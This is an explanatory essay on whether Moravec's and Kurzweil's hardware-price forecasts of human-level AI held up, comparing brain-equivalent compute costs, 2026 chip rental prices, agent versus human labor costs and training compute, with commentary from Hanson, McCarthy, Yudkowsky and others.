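He doubted that ten people could do it anyway. He thought AI would come from a lot of trial and error and some luck, which depends on "having enough lottery tickets". Even if they succeeded, few uses would justify $10 million a year for one AI, and most customers would have to wait several more years for the price to fall.

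Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without a production function, an equation for how quickly researchers make successful discoveries given their number and the speed of their machines. One could use that equation and the number of discoveries needed to work out the best mix of people and computers. The model alone doesn't show whether 125 researchers in year 17 is more realistic than 1,000 in year 20. Hanson added that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

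The model is also hard to reconcile with the $1,000 threshold. In it, the workstation that eventually runs a human-level AI costs $100,000 a year, the same as the researcher using it. That figure includes support as well as hardware, but it is much closer than $1,000 is to what an employer would compare with a salary.

### The threshold as an hourly cost

A $1,000 machine that runs continuously for three years costs about 4 cents an hour. If it runs only 40 hours a week, it costs 16 cents an hour. Both figures are far below any normal wage, so $1,000 is a much stricter test than "cheaper than a person".

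*Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), by AI Impacts, a research project that studies when AI might reach human level, works out a break-even hardware price from human wages. It assumes that people earn very roughly $100 an hour. At that hourly rate, hardware that ran continuously for three years could cost $2.6 million. The break-even price depends on both the wage and the hours worked. The US median wage is much lower, roughly $25 an hour, and most people work about 40 hours a week.

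| Use over three years | Break-even price at $25 an hour | Break-even price at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours a week (6,240 hours) | $156,000 | $624,000 |
| Continuous (26,280 hours) | $657,000 | $2.6 million |

Even the lowest of these prices is 156 times Moravec's $1,000 threshold, a gap of a little over seven doublings in price-performance. Hardware would reach that price about seven years before it reached $1,000 if price-performance doubled every year, and about twelve years before if it doubled every 1.7 years, the pace Epoch AI measured for recent AI chips.

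These prices cover only the hardware. An RTX 5080 graphics card draws up to 360 watts, which costs about 6 cents an hour at typical US household rates. Over three years of continuous use, the electricity would cost more than the card's $999 list price. An employer would also pay for repairs, software and someone to check the work, and for a robot's body if the job required one. These costs are large compared with the price of a $1,000 computer, but much less so compared with a salary.

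### AI Impacts' conversion in 2015

Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, converted several estimates of the brain's computing speed into hourly costs for AI Impacts. She estimated that renting one FLOP/s for an hour cost about $10^-13, and multiplied that by each estimate in FLOP/s. For Moravec's figure, she first converted 100 million MIPS into about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, using an empirical relationship between the two units.

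3 × 10^13 FLOP/s × $10^-13 = $3 an hour

Grace also assumed that computing got ten times cheaper every four years, which gave a date when each estimate would fall to $100 an hour. The three largest estimates come from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 study of what it would take to emulate a brain at different levels of detail.

| Brain estimate | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 | Reaches $100 an hour |
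|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 | $3 | about 2009 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 | about 2019 |
| Emulation of spiking neurons | 10^18 | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Emulation of the cells' electrical behavior | 10^22 | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Emulation of the cells' chemistry | 10^25 | $1 trillion | 2055 |

Moravec's $1,000 threshold puzzled Grace. She expected someone to build an AI by the time its hardware cost about $1 million, which would happen twelve years earlier at the rate of progress she used. A machine that replaced a $50-an-hour worker for three years would be worth roughly $1 million.

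The later dates in her table depend heavily on how fast hardware prices are assumed to fall. By 2017 AI Impacts thought that prices were falling tenfold only every 10 to 16 years. It used a new estimate of the brain's computing power, 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s, inferred from how fast the brain moves information. On that basis, it gave a 30 percent chance that human-level hardware at human cost already existed, a 45 percent chance that it would arrive by 2040, and a 25 percent chance that it would come later.

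### Renting a brain's worth of hardware in 2026

Rental prices now allow a more direct comparison. In mid-October 2026, customers were paying $2.74 an hour for NVIDIA's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives late-November prices for two newer chips, $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300.

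Dividing these rents by NVIDIA's peak speeds gives the hourly cost of brain-equivalent hardware.

| Brain estimate (operations per second) | H100 at 32 bits | H100 at 16 bits | B200 at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec; Kurzweil in 2024) | $4.10 | $0.28 | $0.11 |
| 10^15 (probably enough, according to Carlsmith) | $41 | $2.80 | $1.10 |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil in 2005) | $410 | $28 | $11 |
| 10^18 (emulation of spiking neurons) | $41,000 | $2,800 | $1,100 |

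On Moravec's estimate, renting the hardware costs less than the median wage at any precision. On Kurzweil's 2005 estimate, it costs about the same as the median wage at 16 bits and less than half as much at 4 bits, where a single B300 exceeds 10^16 operations per second. $1,000 is still far too little to buy Kurzweil's machine, but renting one can already cost less than hiring a person. Emulating spiking neurons still costs at least ten times the $100 an hour that Grace projected for 2027.

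Memory is still the obstacle. Holding Moravec's 100 terabytes would take 1,250 H100s, which together rent for about $3,400 an hour, more than almost anyone earns.

### What AI agents and people cost for the same work

Hardware saves no wages until a program makes it do useful work, so it is better to compare what people and AI agents cost for the same job. Agents are programs that carry out a task in many steps. Much of the evidence comes from METR, a research organization that tests agents, mostly on software tasks. *Compute as People*, an essay on how many workers the world's AI chips could replace, quotes two of METR's results. METR found that more than 80 percent of successful agent runs cost less than a tenth as much as a person, valuing an engineer's time at $143.61 an hour. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, an eight-hour agent run cost about $123, while a human expert cost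 about $1,855.

Both comparisons favor the agents. The first leaves out the cost of failed runs and of detecting them. The second compares equal amounts of time rather than equal results.

In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, reached a less favorable result from a METR chart. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in 50% of attempts. Ord divided the cost of reaching a given horizon by its length to get an hourly rate. The models' lowest rates ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer.

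Ord found that hourly costs rose steeply with task length. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, the limit of its ability, and still failed half the time. Ord cautioned that METR had apparently estimated OpenAI's prices from an older model, so these figures could be several times too high. His method probably overstates them further, because METR's chart shows the maximum budget allowed for each task, and many successful runs finish well below it.

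All these models are now more than a year old, and the cost of matching them has fallen quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI put the decline across five benchmarks at 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or about thirteenfold a year. Chips became only about 1.5 times more cost-effective each year, so most of the savings must have come from other sources, such as smaller models and more efficient ways of running them. Neither Moravec's nor Kurzweil's price curve included these savings.

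The best models don't necessarily get cheaper, though. Gundlach and colleagues noted that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from using more expensive models. A low price per task also helps only if the work is good enough. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

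### Paying by the hour or the token

Moravec needed a cheap machine because he imagined one computer inside each robot. AI companies instead keep their models in data centers and charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. Other companies rent out AI chips by the hour. A customer with ten minutes of work pays for ten minutes, without buying a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars. At October's price, $1,000 rented an H100 chip for 365 hours, or about nine 40-hour weeks.

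Sharing a chip among customers also gets more work out of it. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's stored numbers from memory, and it can use each read to serve many customers at once. A person running the same model alone at home leaves most of the chip's arithmetic circuits idle. The largest models also need many chips working together. When Epoch AI estimated how many requests the world's newest NVIDIA chips could serve, it assumed they ran in racks of 72. Companies therefore do use multimillion-dollar machines for work that people can do, but each machine serves many customers at once.

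Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how much labor AI agents could supply. They started from projected shipments of high-speed memory, the part that limits chip production, and calculated how many agents the resulting chips could run. In their full report, they estimate that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most capable models. Because agents can work all 168 hours of a week, they could work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a more efficient model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

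These figures count hours, but agents can work much faster than people, and the quality of their work varies. Li and Bye also calculated that if a fifth of this computing power were sold at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. That implies a price of roughly $9 to $90 for each hour an agent runs, depending on which ends of the two ranges are paired. An agent running nonstop on one of the best models can therefore cost more per hour than a median worker, and whether it saves money depends on how much it gets done.

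Customers can benefit without replacing a whole worker. In August 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos published a survey of 1,106 employed US adults. One in five said AI now did work they had once given to a coworker or contractor.

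## Did human-level AI arrive when the hardware did?

By December 2026, one or two thousand dollars bought hardware at or near Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. AI could do a great deal of intellectual work by then, but not the full range as well as people can. The hardware and the AI arrived within a few years of each other, but developers had trained the best models on machines millions of times more powerful than a home computer, rather than on the cheap machines whose date Moravec and Kurzweil had forecast.

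### Moravec's case that hardware sets the pace

Moravec drew his evidence from the history of AI research. By his account, computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Funding was tight and the number of research groups grew, so researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. In the 1960s a few million dollars bought a good fraction of a MIPS. A full MIPS cost $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 a few years later, and $1,000 in 1990. After that, researchers had no reason to buy cheaper machines, and the power available to AI programs rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

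AI programs improved as computers got faster. Good programs for reading printed text appeared when ordinary machines reached 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces followed at 100 MIPS. Mobile robots could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s, but in the 1990s they were driving across the country.

Chess programs kept improving throughout the thirty lean years because computer makers lent their fastest machines to chess projects for the publicity. This is the most useful part of Moravec's evidence, since it helps separate the effect of computing power from the effect of time. It does so only partly because, as Moravec noted, the prestige of chess also attracted talented programmers and machine designers.

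### Were ideas or knowledge the real shortage?

An earlier version of the argument had failed to convince McCarthy, Moravec's adviser. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. He also saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would get there even on machines a billion times faster, a thousand times the increase Moravec considered necessary. But he granted that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

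McCarthy also pointed out that Moravec's claim about vision could already be tested. If only speed was missing, a slow computer should be able to interpret a picture given enough time. By Moravec's figures, the laboratory's computer would need 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, to process one picture fully, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer machine would need about nine hours, but nobody had a program that could do the processing.

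This is a strong objection to the idea that hardware was the only obstacle, but a weaker one to the idea that hardware set the pace, because researchers find programs by trial and error. If each picture took two days, Moravec could have tested fewer than 200 a year.

Hanson objected in 1998 that Moravec had picked favorable examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis and speech recognition because those fields seemed to need fast computers. They worked instead on problems that were hard because a program had to know so much, and faster machines would not necessarily help with those. Moravec replied that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" by trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most human intuition is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether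 that knowledge would also accumulate as fast as hardware improved. Moravec conceded only that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, such as when a few researchers were suddenly given enormous computing power.

Language models have since made Hanson's distinction less clear. They acquire knowledge by training on huge amounts of text, so how much they learn depends heavily on computing power. But somebody had to discover that this works, and Moravec couldn't have predicted the date of that discovery from hardware prices.

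Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence, made a broader objection in the same commentary. Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make each second, but it had achieved little. Duch thought that speed was necessary but that machines also needed the right structure, including ways to represent common sense, time and space. Moravec answered that scale mattered more than most AI researchers believed. He noted that nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence, though its brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, while the computers that researchers had been using fell short by a factor of a hundred million.

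MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (2026) supports Moravec with a thought experiment. Many of the basic ideas behind today's AI are decades old. Claude Shannon described statistical prediction of the next word in 1948, and Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, in 1957. The researchers estimated what it would have cost to train a leading 2026 model, at about 10^26 operations, on the hardware of different periods.

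| Year | Hardware | Cost in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | ENIAC, an early electronic computer | $9 billion trillion |
| 2012 | Titan, then the fastest supercomputer | $12 billion |
| 2026 | Rented H100 chips at $1.50 an hour | $105 million |

The 1946 figure is 70 million times the size of today's world economy. At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour for an H100, the last figure would be about $190 million, which would not materially change the comparison. The comparison shows that no amount of insight would have produced this kind of AI in Shannon's time, but not that hardware was enough, because it assumes the necessary algorithms and training data were available. The MIT group argues, plausibly, that faster computers would also have brought the algorithms and data sooner, by showing researchers which ideas worked and by making the internet possible, but this is hard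 to test.

### Kurzweil's route to the software

Kurzweil agreed with Duch that hardware alone was not enough, and he expected the software to come from studying the brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument that by the end of the 2020s scientists would understand the brain well enough to copy its methods. Kurzweil observed that the resolution of brain scanners and the amount of data in brain-research databases were both doubling every year, and that researchers quickly turned such data into working models of brain regions. He bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

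AI Impacts noted that Kurzweil showed brain research was growing quickly but never measured how much of it human-level software would need, so the growth rate alone couldn't give a date. Companies later built language models without first working out how the brain handles language. MIT FutureTech already counts the Turing test as a goal computers have reached. Kurzweil's date may therefore prove more accurate than his reasoning, although a machine that can pass as a person in conversation may still be unable to do a person's job.

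### Did Moravec predict AI for 2010?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, used Moravec as his first example of a method that he thinks never works. The essay is largely an invented dialogue, in which a fictional Moravec announces in 1988 that strong AI will arrive around 2010, because that is when a supercomputer will match the brain. The character adds that even two errors of a factor of ten would move the date by only about seven years.

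According to Yudkowsky, the fictional Moravec's mistake is to predict the date of AI from available computing power alone. The date also depends on how much researchers know about building minds, and on how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of available computing power but almost no information about the other two factors. Yudkowsky was confident that a skilled enough builder could match a human mind with fewer operations than the brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to split its work among billions of slow parts. A chip can perform a billion steps one after another, and can use methods that the brain cannot.

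Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay replied that the real Moravec had never given 2010 as the date of AI. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, traced the claim to a passage in *Mind Children* that projects brain-equivalent hardware before 2010 for a supercomputer and by 2030 for a personal computer. He read the book as predicting major effects from AI sometime between those dates. Another commenter cited a section headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, checked the book and concluded that the 40 years referred to the hardware. The clearest statement about AI he found was that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by about 2038.

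Moravec's later writings support the commenters. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots* (1999), expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

| Source | Date for the hardware | Date for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | before 2010 (supercomputer); by 2030 (personal computer) | machines surpass people by about 2038 |
| 1998 paper | before 2030 (home computer) | machines match people at everything by about 2048 |
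| 1998 reply to commentators | none given | "AI around 2020" |
| *Rise of the Robots*, 1999 | 2029 to 2039 (typical personal computer) | humanlike robot by 2040 |

These dates are not very consistent, and the earliest AI date comes from an informal reply in which Moravec explained why he preferred patient work to campaigning for a crash program. But none of the dates is 2010, and he had given an economic reason not to expect AI on the first supercomputer that was big enough. Yudkowsky responded that Moravec might have revised a failing forecast between 1988 and 1998. The 1988 book already gives the later dates, so this doesn't make the example correct.

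However, Yudkowsky's argument about algorithms doesn't depend on the example, and the comments contain some evidence on the argument itself. Christiano had commissioned experiments comparing Fritz, the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship, with a much newer one. A team could have won in 1995 while spending about 50 times less on computing if it had modern software, or well over 1,000 times less if it had modern hardware, so by that measure hardware had contributed more. But the old program could not reach the newer one's standard on any realistic amount of hardware, so by that measure software was what mattered.

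Mark Xu, another commenter, offered an explanation that fits both results. Each method improves with more computing power up to a point, after which extra power does little, and new methods raise that point. If so, hardware can drive steady progress for decades if people keep finding new methods in time, as Moravec assumed in his forecasts. Carl Shulman, who also defended forecasts based on hardware, gave a reason to give computing power more weight anyway: it had grown by many factors of ten, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few factors of ten.

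### What trained today's AI

The strongest models of late 2026 still fell short of what Epoch AI expects of its own employees, but they were improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the top score on its index of model capabilities has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. For scale, the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 was about 8 points. Even models that anyone can download can do demanding technical work. According to an October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, one such model, GLM 5.3, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on unpatched copies for about $1,000 per attack.

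Moravec guessed that factory computers would be perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots they trained, or 10^17 operations per second for a robot with 10^14. The actual ratio is far higher. The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI is Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations in total. Newer models have probably used more, since Grok 4 dates from July 2025 and training runs have been growing fivefold a year.

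| Machine | Operations per second | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's robot | 10^14 | 32,000 years | 160,000 years |
| Moravec's factory supercomputer | 10^17 | 32 years | 160 years |
| Largest known AI data center, November 2026 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 19 hours | 4 days |

The last row is for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, each rated at about 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits. That makes it 15 million times as powerful as Moravec's robot. All the times assume that the machine runs at full speed. Training usually runs at about 40 percent of full speed, so Grok 4 would take about ten days instead of four.

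Even these figures leave out most of the work. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only around a tenth of that money went to the final training of released models. Much of the rest paid for experiments, the trial and error that Moravec thought AI would need.

Since 2020, according to Epoch AI, the computing used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Most of the growth in computing therefore came from higher spending, and a minor part came from the falling prices that Moravec and Kurzweil had charted. Moravec was right that AI would improve with computing power, but he did not expect companies to spend so much more on it that their computing grew far faster than falling prices alone would allow.

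A comparison with human learning also suggests that something besides hardware is still missing. On Moravec's estimate, a brain performs about 10^23 operations in its first 30 years. Grok 4's training took about 5,000 times as many, or about 50 times as many as a brain performs on Kurzweil's 2005 estimate. The comparison is not quite fair, because evolution had already done a lot of the brain's training and because Grok 4 knows far more facts than any person. Still, it fits Duch's and McCarthy's view that there are better methods to find.

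### AI on one graphics card

Running a finished model takes much less computing than training it, so the most direct test of Moravec's forecast is what the best available software can do on a machine with the computing power he estimated for the brain. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a top-end gaming card, performs about 10^14 operations per second at 32-bit precision, which matches his estimate. In August 2025, when the card cost less than $2,500, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on it matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

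One of these small models, EXAONE 4.0 32B, scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent about seven months earlier. GPT-4, which needed a data center to run, scored 31 percent in June 2023, only a little better than guessing. EXAONE has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, while Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion.

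The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, about 1/3,000 of the 100 terabytes Moravec thought a brain holds. Either his figure was far too high for this kind of knowledge, or answering science questions requires only a small part of what a brain stores, and probably both are true.

Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer than 12 months. Its measurement of that lag is still the only one for consumer cards in its list of studies on open models, which runs to late October 2026. More recent studies cover downloadable models of any size, most of which need much bigger machines. Epoch AI found that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, and the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

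Software has improved a great deal even on unchanged hardware. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best downloadable model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, whose memory stayed at 128 gigabytes. Between May 2024 and May 2026, its score on one index of model ability rose from 10 to 47. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, which reads too much into the index, since a score of 20 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 10. But the improvement is large, and the 2024 laptop could have run the 2026 model if anyone had trained it by then. This supports Yudkowsky's point that the hardware AI needs depends on what its builders know.

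A machine at Moravec's level can now outscore most people on a science exam, but it can't yet take over a job, and in practice these models are still assistants. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis described using one in a small software business in 2026. It ran on a professional graphics card that was more expensive than the RTX 5090 and paid for itself within two or three months. Yet Ellis could not trust the model to work unsupervised, because it sometimes made things up or got stuck repeating itself, especially when compressed to fit a consumer card.

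### The rising flood

Moravec also predicted the order in which machines would overtake people. He compared human abilities to a landscape and computing power to water flooding it. Arithmetic and rote memorization were the lowlands, and the water had covered them by the 1950s. Chess and theorem proving were the foothills, which the water was just reaching in 1998. The highest peaks were locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, and he expected the water to cover them within another half century.

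The heights reflect how long evolution had worked on each ability. Moravec argued that hundreds of millions of years of finding food and escaping predators had made the brain extremely good at recognizing things and moving around. Arithmetic had never mattered for survival, so people use billions of neurons and take minutes to do calculations that a few hundred suitably rewired neurons could do in milliseconds.

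Computers came to match people at the tasks Moravec called the foothills, such as proving theorems, as he expected. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years. By 2026 AI systems were proving conjectures that had been open for much longer.

Moravec ranked social interaction with the most difficult physical skills, but computers could hold a convincing conversation before they could do housework. In *Rise of the Robots* he had expected robots to repeat evolution, gaining the abilities of a lizard at 5,000 MIPS, then those of a mouse at 100,000 and a monkey at 5 million. Abstract reasoning would come last, at 100 million MIPS, and would build on perception and movement. Language models skipped the earlier stages and learned to reason from text, without a body.

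Robots have improved more slowly than the computers that run them. Moravec expected that by 2010 person-sized robots would be able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Ordinary computers had passed 5,000 MIPS by then, but the only household robots in wide use were small specialized machines such as vacuum cleaners. Self-driving cars also took longer to develop than early results suggested. In 1995 an experimental car called Navlab V steered itself for more than 95 percent of a trip across the United States, using a system built around a 25-MIPS laptop. Waymo, a sister company of Google, did not open a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix until 2020.

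AI models are now quickly getting better at seeing what to do in manual work. Epoch AI tested models on photographs of people's progress in assembling IKEA furniture, and the best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in the ten months to September 2026. The test involves no robot, so a high score doesn't show that a machine could pick up a screw and drive it in.

Moravec thought computing power was the main obstacle, and said it would count against this view if robots with enough power to match the whole brain still lacked some human or animal skill. Learning on the job may be such a skill. He expected his mouse-level robot to get better at its chores by repeating what had worked and avoiding what had not. Companies do train models with similar rewards, but mostly before releasing them. In July 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test of whether models improve at a complex board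 game by playing it repeatedly, and the first results suggested that they struggle to. The data centers that run these models have vastly more than 100,000 MIPS, so a lack of raw speed is unlikely to be the reason.
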